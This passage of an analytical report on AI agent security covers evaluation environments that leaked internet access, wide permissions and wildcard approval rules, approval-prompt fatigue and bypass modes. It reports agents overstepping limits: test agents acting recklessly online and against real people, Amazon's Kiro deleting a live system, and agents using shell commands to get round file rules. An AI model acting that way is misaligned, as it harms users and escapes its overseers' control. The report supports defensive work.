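Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first post, comes closest to blaming haste. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and it suspects that flaws in those environments contributed to the incidents. Those flaws might help explain why the models behaved recklessly, but would not explain the open connection.

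Companies may prefer reporting a misconfiguration to admitting that they rushed, so deadlines may have played a part even though the companies don't mention them. On the evidence they have published, though, this was a configuration mistake and not a bypass, because nobody appears to have knowingly left the connection open. The incident shows the harm an unchecked assumption can do, but it provides little evidence about the effect of deadlines.

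The companies also disagree about how much the models' own behaviour mattered. Google does not regard its incidents as a case of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure, but by September it had concluded that its models had been reckless and tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. A threat model of the next evaluation should cover both the internet connection and what the agent might do with it.

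Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the exercise is solvable, since agents often look elsewhere when they can't reach their target. It also wants prompts to instruct the agent ("You should not access the internet") rather than describe its environment, since the description may be wrong. These steps would have taken little effort at the start. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a contract's list of permitted targets and stop conditions can be correct and still depend on the environment behaving as both sides expect.

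In a separate incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access, and some of them acted against real people. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most evaluation activity around the start of October, about two months after it disclosed the incident.

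### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model can write a list of threats from a description of a system in minutes, which seems to solve the shortage of expertise. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, cites a ready-made tool for this, STRIDE-GPT.

The most relevant evaluation is *Auspex* (2025), though it is not independent because the paper presents its own drafting tool. Six of eight experts reported that the threats Auspex generated for their systems were realistic, and they saw little need to change the categories it had assigned. The main outlier was a platform that runs other applications, whereas Auspex mainly handles single applications. The result is encouraging but not firm, because there were only eight experts.

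Other studies test only whether models can classify known threats. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the names of six threats and asked which STRIDE types each belonged to. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, ran a similar test on threats to 5G mobile networks, with eight models in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Newer models may well classify threats more accurately, but even perfect classification would not show that a model can find a threat nobody has named, the step most *AsIf* participants found challenging.

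The *Auspex* ratings measure only precision, the share of listed threats that are realistic. A team also needs recall, the share of real threats that appear on the list. Suppose a draft lists ten threats to the refund agent, nine of them realistic, and the agent faces twenty. Precision is 90%, but recall is 45%. Experts rating those ten threats would be pleased with the draft, though it might omit the double refund. To measure recall, researchers need a reference list of real threats, perhaps drawn from specialists working separately or from later incidents.

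A draft can also miss threats if the description it starts from is wrong or incomplete. If Irregular had given a drafting tool a description of an environment with no internet access, the draft could not have included the open connection. If the refund team forgets to mention that customers write the delivery notes, the draft will probably treat the order database as trusted. A meeting may not correct such errors either, but it gives the developer who built the order form a chance to point them out.

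It makes sense to use a draft before the meeting. The refund team could generate a list on Monday morning and delete the threats that don't apply. That would leave the afternoon to check the facts in the description, add what the tool missed and decide on a response to each threat. Two of the four responses in the table depend on who can change the website and how much loss the shop will accept, and a general-purpose tool won't have that information unless somebody supplies it.

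A quickly generated draft also makes it easier to treat threat modelling as a formality. On Thursday, a developer could generate twelve pages of plausible threats, attach them to the release ticket and leave the refund tool as it was. This would pass any check that only requires a file to be attached. People may also dismiss what a machine finds. Anthropic reports that its human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. A reviewer at the shop would learn more by asking what the team changed because of the list of threats than by checking that the list exists.

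## Permissions granted more widely than the task needs

The refund agent needed to read one more database table. The developer switched it to the administrator's account, which also allowed it to delete every table.

### Five places to set a limit

The team can limit the agent's access at five layers.

| Layer | Narrow setting for the refund agent | What a wide setting would allow |
|---|---|---|
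| Tools | Read email, look up an order, pay a refund | With a shell, the agent could run any command |
| Arguments | The refund tool accepts only an order number | A refund of any amount to any card |
| Credential | A database account that can only read orders | Editing or deleting every order |
| Network | Connections only to the mail, database and payment services | Sending customers' addresses to any website |
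| Lifetime | The payment credential expires after each task | Anyone who copies it could use it months later |

The layers matter most when one of them fails. A tool that only looks up orders may still have the administrator's password, which makes no difference while the tool works properly. But if a flaw in the tool lets a customer's text alter the database command, the damage depends on the account's rights, and can range from the customer seeing one wrong order to the shop losing every order.

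Companies now sell software that sets several of these limits together. Help Net Security's *Postman Passport controls API access without exposing credentials* (2026) describes a product that controls calls to APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service. With it, a security team can allow a single action on one path of one host. An agent gets a short-lived identity for one task, and any helper agents it starts inherit only part of its permissions.

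### Why the right limit is hard to specify

Least privilege, the principle behind scoped permissions, is much older than AI agents, and *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* cites papers on it from 1966 and 1975. A developer can read an ordinary program's code, list every file and service it uses, and grant access to those. The developer can't make that list in advance for an agent, because the model generates the steps during the task.

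Let *N*ᵢ be the set of permissions that task *i* turns out to need, and *G* the set the team grants. For every task to finish, *G* must contain all of them:

*G* ⊇ *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₖ

An agent that holds the permissions for all its tasks usually has more than any one task needs. A customer who only asks when her kettle will arrive needs an order lookup and a reply, but the agent answering her can also pay refunds. The team could grant the payment right only for emails that call for a refund. It would then need a way to identify those emails, and if it uses the model for this, a convincing email can influence the result.

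The team could also log which permissions the agent uses in trial runs and grant only those, but this can miss rare needs. If one email in 200 requires an extra table, there is about a 61% chance (0.995^100) that none of 100 independent trial emails will need it. The team would then learn of the gap after launch, when a customer's request fails. A permission that is too wide produces no error message, so nobody complains about it.

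Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio similarly told Help Net Security that organisations struggle to decide on a new agent's permissions and are reluctant to interfere with work it already does well. He advises teams to write down the three or four things an agent needs to do and restrict it to those. This would work well for the refund agent, but less well for a coding agent that needs a compiler in the morning and a database tool in the afternoon.

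### Wildcard rules

Many coding agents let developers list commands that can run without an approval prompt. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the entry `Bash(python:*)` approves any shell command that starts with "python". A busy developer might add this rule because she is tired of repeatedly approving one test, `python test_refunds.py`.

A rule that lets an agent run Python lets it run any code it gives Python, whether in a file or typed directly into the command. That code can delete folders, read saved passwords, send data to a website or open another shell. Unless something else restricts the agent, such as a sandbox, the rule allows almost anything the developer's own account can do on that computer. Adding a rule against curl, a common download program, would not help much, because Python can make the same connection itself.

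Approving only `python test_refunds.py` is much better, but an agent that can edit that file could still put new code in it and run that code with the approved command.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Red Hat, treats rules like this as broad execution grants. These grants include permission to run shells, programs that download and run packages, and text utilities such as awk and sed, which can also run commands.

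Even specialists can misjudge what a rule allows. The find program searches for files, but it can also delete them or run a command on each one. Kapner and colleagues' program therefore counted wildcard rules for find as broad grants, as did a second program they wrote to check the first. Claude Code's documentation says that these rules do not pre-approve using find to delete files or run commands, and the researchers removed 62 findings when they noticed. A developer who misjudges `Bash(python:*)` makes the more dangerous mistake of allowing more than they intended.

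### Borrowed, permanent and shared credentials

Developers can also save time on credentials, often by lending the agent their own. The refund team's developer can publish the shop's website and read its sales accounts, so an agent using her access token can do both. The logs will show her name for everything the agent does, and revoking the token in an emergency will interrupt her work too. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or personal tokens (Help Net Security, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, 2026). In the same survey, 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did. Borrowed identities would make that harder, though the survey doesn't show how many of the failures they caused.

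A thief can use a token that never expires long after the agent has finished with it. If a task takes ten minutes and its token lasts a year, the token is valid for more than 50,000 times as long as the task needs. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 40% of developers in the company's survey gave agents access that continued after the task ended.

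They may have had a good reason, since 38% of respondents in the same survey reported outages or delays caused by credential problems such as expiry. One network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential and nobody noticed until things broke. A permanent token prevents that kind of failure, so it appeals to anyone responsible for keeping a service running.

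The remaining shortcut is to give several agents one service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the shop adds an agent that writes promotional emails and connects it through the refund agent's account. Both agents can now read the customer list and pay refunds, so a prompt injection in the marketing agent can make it pay out the shop's money. If the shop suspects a problem with one agent, disabling the account shuts off both.

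ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human identities. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents and other software, commissioned the survey.

### Wide grants in public repositories

Kapner and colleagues examined configuration files instead of asking people. They searched GitHub for projects that advertised or distributed tools for coding agents, and found 9,295 candidates through topic labels, project descriptions, plugin marketplaces and thirty curated lists. They removed 3,065 with no agent components, 1,633 with only instruction files and 1,322 with too few components. Removing duplicates and failed scans left 3,171 repositories.

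Of these, 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions that sometimes include scripts. The other 2,660 were setups, meaning repositories that combined at least two kinds of component, such as skills, permission settings and connections to outside tools. Most of those connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools.

| Finding | Setups affected | Share of all 2,660 setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
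|---|---|---|---|
| Broad execution grant in the settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Broad tool preapproval in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Unpinned MCP tool package | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |

The last column matters because a repository without a settings file can't contain a broad permission grant. Only 533 setups had settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments), and about one in eight of those contained a broad grant.

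A permission rule in the settings applies until somebody removes it, whereas Claude Code clears a skill's preapproval at the user's next message. Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt still apply while the preapproval is active.

Unpinned packages are a separate problem from broad permissions. A configuration file that names a tool to download but not its version may install different code next month. If an attacker takes over the package, the attacker's code runs with whatever access the tool has on the developer's computer. Pinning the version would stop the code from changing unnoticed, but it wouldn't narrow the agent's permissions. The paper's headline figure of 409 setups (15.4%) includes unpinned packages. The 165 setups (6.2%) with a broad grant in either the settings or a skill are a closer measure of permissions wider than the task needs.

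That figure is a fair guide to what developers publish, but it could overstate the number of dangerous setups. The researchers did not know what each project's task required, and some projects may have needed a broad grant or used it inside a sandbox. The figure could also be too low, because their list of risky commands omits some build tools and Git commands that can run code, and they did not check how many wide grants the scanner missed.

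### Files that declare no limits

The problem appears much worse in *A Deterministic Control Plane*, the study of 10,008 repositories. Only 31 of 6,145 configuration files for coding agents (0.5%) declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows, the files that automate testing and release.

The study's method explains much of the contrast. Only 846 of the repositories contained any agent configuration, and the files counted include instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, where developers write advice in ordinary language. GitHub Actions has a standard block for permissions, while the agent formats have no common syntax for them. The study's author searched for limits with text patterns, and 6 of the 37 matches were false. The author calls the result indicative and warns that a few more errors would change it materially.

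The two studies also measured different things. Kapner and colleagues counted files that grant too much, while *A Deterministic Control Plane* counted files that set no limit. A repository with one page of coding advice and no permission settings would count as a gap in *A Deterministic Control Plane*, but Kapner and colleagues would have excluded it. Neither study's data would show whether the agent in that repository asks for approval before every command or whether its user has switched the prompts off on her own machine.

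### What companies report

Surveys by security and software companies suggest that wide or unmanaged access is far more common. 1Password, which sells password management and access controls, surveyed 1,000 employees of American firms with at least 250 staff, half of them in IT or security and half in development. Atwell reports that agents were reaching unapproved data at 41% of their organisations. Of all respondents, 27% reported a security incident or breach from "overprivileged non-human identities", though that category also includes service accounts and API keys that AI agents don't use.

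In the Illumio survey of 1,100 decision-makers, about a quarter said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when they named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what the agent may do, the lowest share for any option.

Postman surveyed developers, architects and executives for its annual report on APIs. Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* describes companies that put agents to work before deciding who should hold the credentials. ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か* reports that, of the survey's 8,953 respondents, 39.7% had not begun to address credentials and identity for agents, and 30.1% let agents share credentials with ordinary programs. But only 25.1% of organisations had agents in production,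 so some of the 39.7% may have had no agent that needed a credential.

The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. Cequence, another security vendor, reports that 94% of enterprises trust that their agents do not have too much access, although only a third enforce that limit. The two results can't both be accurate for the same companies, and the second suggests many respondents are guessing.

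### Why the files and the surveys disagree

Part of the gap exists because public files are incomplete. A developer's personal settings usually stay on her own machine, and a company's live credentials should never be in a public repository. When the refund team switched to the administrator's account, it changed a login stored on a server, so a scan of the shop's public code would not reveal the problem.

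The unit of counting matters as well. Kapner and colleagues counted repositories, while most of the surveys' questions were about whole organisations. Suppose that each agent has a 6.2% chance of a wide grant, the rate in the Red Hat setups, and that a company runs twenty independent agents. The chance that at least one has a wide grant is

1 − (1 − 0.062)^20 ≈ 72%

Teams copy each other's settings, so agents in one company are not independent. Still, the calculation shows that a low rate per agent is compatible with a high rate per company.

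The surveys also count agents whose permissions may not be excessive. An agent with a permanent credential may only be able to read one table, and a shared account may have very few rights. Palo Alto Networks found that nearly three quarters of organisations let agents modify code, release settings or production systems, but a coding agent needs to modify code to do its job.

The companies behind these surveys sell products that address the problem, including 1Password's access controls and Postman's Passport. They choose the questions and the headlines, and worrying answers help sales, which is a reason to discount the exact percentages but not to assume that the problem is rare. The surveys are probably more accurate about credentials, which public files hardly reveal, while the repository study is better evidence about wildcard rules. It would be more convincing to compare the rights each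 live agent holds with the rights it used over several months, which cloud providers have the logs to do.

Evidence that deadlines lead to overly wide permissions is weaker still. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 39% of organisations said that pressure to release quickly hindered fixes before deployment, and 30% blamed the lack of clear rules for accepting a risk, but those answers concern security flaws in general, not permissions specifically. Delinea, which sells identity controls, reports that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen such controls for AI. That finding is more relevant, but the pressure may come from a general push to adopt AI, which can last for years without a release date.

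### A deleted system at AWS

In December 2025, a 13-hour outage in one AWS region in mainland China affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, and it chose to delete and recreate the system. Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes until AWS made peer review mandatory after the outage.

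Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says no customer contacted it about the interruption. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an AI tool, and a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". According to The Stack, Amazon called the claim that the second outage had affected AWS "entirely false".

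Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the permissions, while the employee's account is hard for outsiders to check. But Amazon and the employee agree that the access was too wide.

If the newspaper's account is right, the interruption happened because Kiro tried to delete a system that customers were using and the role Amazon had given it allowed the deletion. A role without permission to delete production systems would have blocked the request, and a more careful agent would not have made it. Amazon can therefore be right that the misconfigured role caused the interruption, but the agent would still be partly at fault.

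Amazon's comparison with manual work also leaves out how often engineers and agents act. Suppose an engineer and an agent each make one destructive mistake in 10,000 changes. An engineer who makes 1,000 changes a year will make about one such mistake a decade, while an agent that makes 20,000 changes a year with the same role will make about two a year. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, The Decoder reports. Even if the rate per change is the same, a permission that was tolerable for the engineer may be too wide for the agent.

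An agent that manages cloud systems may need to delete and rebuild test copies all day, so forbidding deletion altogether might not have been practical. A better limit would be separate credentials for test and production systems, with only the test credential allowing deletion.

None of these accounts mentions a release date. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, which is pressure to use the tool but not necessarily to finish early. It is also unclear whether anyone bypassed a safeguard. The engineer did if they knew how much the role allowed and let Kiro use it anyway, but if they didn't know, it was a configuration mistake.

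Wide access can also do damage when an agent only reads data. An IT operations executive in 1Password's survey described an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. The resulting reports were inaccurate, and the company took a while to trace the error. The agent chose the wrong source, and its permissions let it read that source without any warning. To prevent this, the company would have had to limit which systems the agent could read, because a read-only account could still have pulled the wrong data.

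## Approval prompts that are switched off or no longer read

When an agent has wider permissions than its task needs, an approval prompt gives a person a last chance to refuse a bad request. On Thursday, the refund team's developer gave up that chance by approving forty refunds without reading them. If one refund in 200 was wrong, there was about an 82% chance (0.995^40) that all forty were right, so she could easily have concluded that reading them was a waste of time.

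The best evidence on such habits comes from coding agents.

### From request to command

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The software that runs the agent checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows the call, refuses it, or makes the agent wait for the developer's decision.

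*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared when six agents ask for approval. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot ask before their built-in editing tools change a file in the project folder, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor make the change without asking. A developer may therefore see few prompts because of the product they use, without having switched any off.

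Many prompts also let users approve later requests in advance. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user told Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file outside the project folder. Codex displayed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it with the command `sed -i` and searched the result. The user could answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". That command can edit any file the user's account can change, so a user who only wants to replace one word may also be approving edits to files they haven't thought about. This is a wildcard grant like the Python rule described earlier, but the user adds it with one keystroke in the middle of a task.

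Once a developer sets a rule that skips some approval prompts, nothing reminds her of it, because its only visible effect is that those prompts stop appearing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise argues that "always allow" answers reduce fatigue but silently widen what the developer trusts. It also describes session-wide grants, where one approval at the start covers everything until the session ends.

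Bypass mode removes the prompts altogether. In Claude Code, a developer turns it on with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Copilot CLI has a YOLO mode, Cursor has Auto-Run, and Dhuri switched off the prompts in Codex CLI for his experiment. The agent keeps the same accounts and passwords, so it can do everything it could do before, but without anyone's approval. The developer also loses the information in the prompts. One software practitioner told researchers that individual permission messages were easy to understand, but reported no longer being sure what the agent was doing once it bypassed them.

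Anthropic calls the flag that bypasses approval prompts "unsafe in most situations", but also explains why developers use it. A sandbox has to be reconfigured for each new capability, and work that needs the network or the host computer breaks its isolation. Bypassing the prompts needs no maintenance, which matters a good deal to developers facing a deadline.

### How many sessions run without approval

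Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the largest set of usage data. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust, and adds that some users may be changing a default they never liked.

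The rise could also partly reflect lighter users dropping out of the comparison. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would separate the two effects.

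The percentages also combine very different risks, counting an agent that fixes a hobby project in a sandbox the same as one with a company's live credentials. But they show that running without prompts is common among the product's heaviest users, so beginners' inexperience can't explain it.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can show

Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and presents the figure alongside its account of approval fatigue. Most requests from a useful agent should be harmless, and a careful person would approve those, so the high rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention.

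Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *h* the share of harmless requests that a reviewer approves, and *m* the share of dangerous ones that the reviewer approves. The overall acceptance rate is

(1 − *d*) × *h* + *d* × *m*

If one request in 200 is dangerous, *d* is 0.5%, and very different reviewers produce nearly the same result.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved | Dangerous requests approved | All requests approved |
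|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Catches every danger but also refuses some harmless requests | 93.5% | 0% | 93% |
| Refuses 7% at random | 93% | 93% | 93% |

If one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that one, but Claude Code's users refuse 14. Most of their refusals must therefore have some other reason, such as a clumsy approach to the task. Some users are evidently reading some of the prompts, but others may not be. If half the prompts went to people who approved everything and the other half to people who refused 14%, the overall approval rate would still be 93%.

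The one in 200 figure is an assumption. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, or one in 125, appear to be irreversible. The two rates are similar in size but refer to different things, since an email to a customer is irreversible but usually harmless. Anthropic's estimate also relies on Claude to classify the actions, and it covers all tool calls, including many that would never trigger an approval prompt.

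Judging whether the prompts protect anybody requires knowing *m*, the approval rate for dangerous requests. Such requests do occur. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and one that tried to alter the structure of a live database. The company collected 52 real cases of agents overstepping, including actions that employees refused and others that someone flagged later. A count of each kind would give a rough idea of how often employees caught the problem in time, but Anthropic gives only the total.

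### What developers say they read

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden, and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read approval prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

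People probably overstate how careful they are when they report on themselves. In answer to another question in the survey, 70.1% of respondents (about 75 people) said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read requests carefully. At least 24 respondents therefore claimed close attention without claiming careful reading.

The respondents' answers may be consistent. Someone can skim most prompts and still stop at an unusual one, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. More than half said they would never grant an agent administrator ("root") access. If people behave as they describe, skimming is a sensible way to use limited attention, and the high acceptance rate for routine requests does no harm.

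That strategy fails when a dangerous request looks routine. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt for `python3 setup.py` doesn't list which files the script will change. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action, then watched the agent do something different from what they had expected.

Developers also can't always tell whether an agent has respected a refusal. The same interviewee had refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and after a while the agent stopped asking and carried on working. It may have found a legitimate alternative, as agents often do after a refusal, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set by refusing. That uncertainty gives people another reason to stop reading the prompts.

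In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. This is a broad measure, since it includes a developer who approves file reads without close review but studies every deletion. Still, reviewing the code afterwards is no substitute for reading the request, because a command that sends a password to a website may leave no trace in the code.

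Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the risks doesn't explain the habit well. This doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because heavy users probably see more incidents and also face more prompts. Still, the pattern suggests that warnings alone won't make developers read the prompts.

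### Hurry and habit

Deadlines come up explicitly in Salerno and colleagues' interviews. One practitioner often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another described having three hours to deliver and said, "I'm not going to read anything". That remark was about reviewing the agent's work in general rather than approval prompts specifically, and it assumed a test before shipping.

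These are the clearest accounts so far of people dropping a safeguard because time was short, but they come from only two people. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined the three causes, so we can't tell how many did so because of time.

Other interviewees stopped reading approval prompts even without a deadline. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Interruptions matter more under a deadline, but repetition wears down attention anyway, and developers who stop reading prompts when work is quiet may not start again when it gets busy.

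The same evidence makes it risky to treat past approvals as instructions. If the refund developer's software counted her forty clicks as consent to automatic refunds, approvals given in one hurried afternoon would become a standing policy. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because repeated approval may come from fatigue or delivery pressure rather than trust.

### An experiment with unwanted requests

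*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often people approve an AI agent's requests to do more than they asked. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant as it took or proposed 18 actions over a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

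One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The assistant then followed those rules. In a third group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user.

People who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the overreach (96 of 238 requests). Suppose an agent overreached only once in 200 requests and its users approved at those same rates. The overall acceptance rate would be

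0.995 × 94.1% + 0.005 × 40.3% ≈ 93.8%

That is very close to Anthropic's 93%, even though these users would be approving two in five of the requests that exceeded their instructions. The match is a coincidence, but it shows why a company can't judge its approval prompts by the overall acceptance rate.

Some of the overreach was arguably helpful. Many users would welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and 30 of the 34 people let the assistant make one. They approved 66 of the other 204 overreach requests, or 32%.

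Standing rules gave weaker protection in the experiment than approving each action, although they may reduce approval fatigue by letting a person decide once, without a queue of prompts, and apply the decision all day. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Yan recruited extra people into the rules group after random assignment had finished, but the original random sample showed a similar gap of 25 points.

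Few of the overreach actions came from the rules themselves, because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions to later prompts. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. Users had approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was understandable, because they couldn't have known this in advance.

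It is harder to explain why people in this group approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% among those who decided on everything. Prompt fatigue is an unlikely reason, because they received fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 compared with 18. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything serious. The comparison is also uneven, because people who chose "never" had removed their likely refusals from the count. Yan says the cause can't be identified from the data.

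Stated preferences also gave limited protection. Before the simulated day began, participants said which actions they would never want the assistant to take. When 56 of those actions later came up as prompts, the same people approved 24.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to developers. Yan excluded software workers, nothing real was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Developers know more about the commands an agent runs, and version control often lets them undo a bad edit. But Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient, whereas a developer may see a shell script. Developers may also answer hundreds of prompts in a session, according to Zhong and colleagues, which could cause far more fatigue than 18 prompts.

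The limit of an "ask" setting does carry over. The setting guarantees that someone can refuse, but the protection depends on that person's answer. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time, which makes them safer only if they keep reading the prompts.

### Reports of damaged files

To study what happens when the checks fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub. Users confirmed harm in 158 of the reports. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect.

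Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, and approval prompts that gave the user too little information were a factor in 31. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a legitimate reason to allow deletion for one job, but the setting applied to the whole project. Users could not fully recover their files in 40% of the reports where the outcome was known.

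The 80 reports show that serious damage happens with the prompts off. They can't show how much bypass mode adds to the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. The 80 make up 28% of the 290 reports, and Anthropic found full automatic approval in 20% to more than 40% of Claude Code sessions. Taken at face value, auto-approved sessions are no more common among the reports than among sessions generally. This comparison is very rough, because the reports cover thirteen agents and Anthropic's figures cover only Claude Code. Auto-approved sessions may also run longer, and a user who lost a folder may not mention having switched off the prompts.

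Zhong and colleagues also found overlapping causes, with the model failing in 168 reports and the software around it in 218. In 77 cases the agent could use a shell command to get around a rule on its built-in tools, for example by reading a forbidden file with another program. A developer who had kept every prompt on might still have lost files in some of these cases. The researchers have an interest in showing that prompts and filters fall short, because they are promoting their own file system, which holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. However, the individual reports are public, so other researchers can check them.

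### Are experienced users careless?

Anthropic argues that heavy users still oversee the agent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users interrupt in around 9%. Anthropic thinks beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Salerno and colleagues found some support for this in a survey, where 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents as they work.

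The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less generous reading of the same data, in which experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, because the interruption rate nearly doubles but more than nine turns in ten still pass without an interruption. The right rate depends on how many turns needed one, which the data don't show.

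Interruptions are also an incomplete measure of supervision. A beginner who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt instead of interrupting. Once she switches the prompts off, she can stop the agent midway only by interrupting, so her interruptions could rise even if she stops it less often overall. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have had less to correct.

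The most common reason people gave for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help. These are mostly ways of steering the work, and none of the common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous, though a developer who corrects a misunderstanding may well prevent damage too.

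Monitoring can replace approval only if it is continuous, and the survey suggests that it often isn't. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 52.3% checked the result once the agent had finished and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring. These groups overlap with those who interrupt the agent, so the same developer may watch closely at some times and hardly at all at others. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. These developers could have grown careless, or they could have moved their attention to a later stage.

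Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable for ordinary code edits. A developer who reads the changes and can reverse them loses little by skipping the prompts, and she may notice more by following the whole task than by judging one command at a time. The interpretation is much less convincing for actions that take effect at once and can't be undone. A person watching the refund agent could stop it after it paid a stranger, but the shop would already have lost that money.

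## Why skipping a safeguard can be rational for one team

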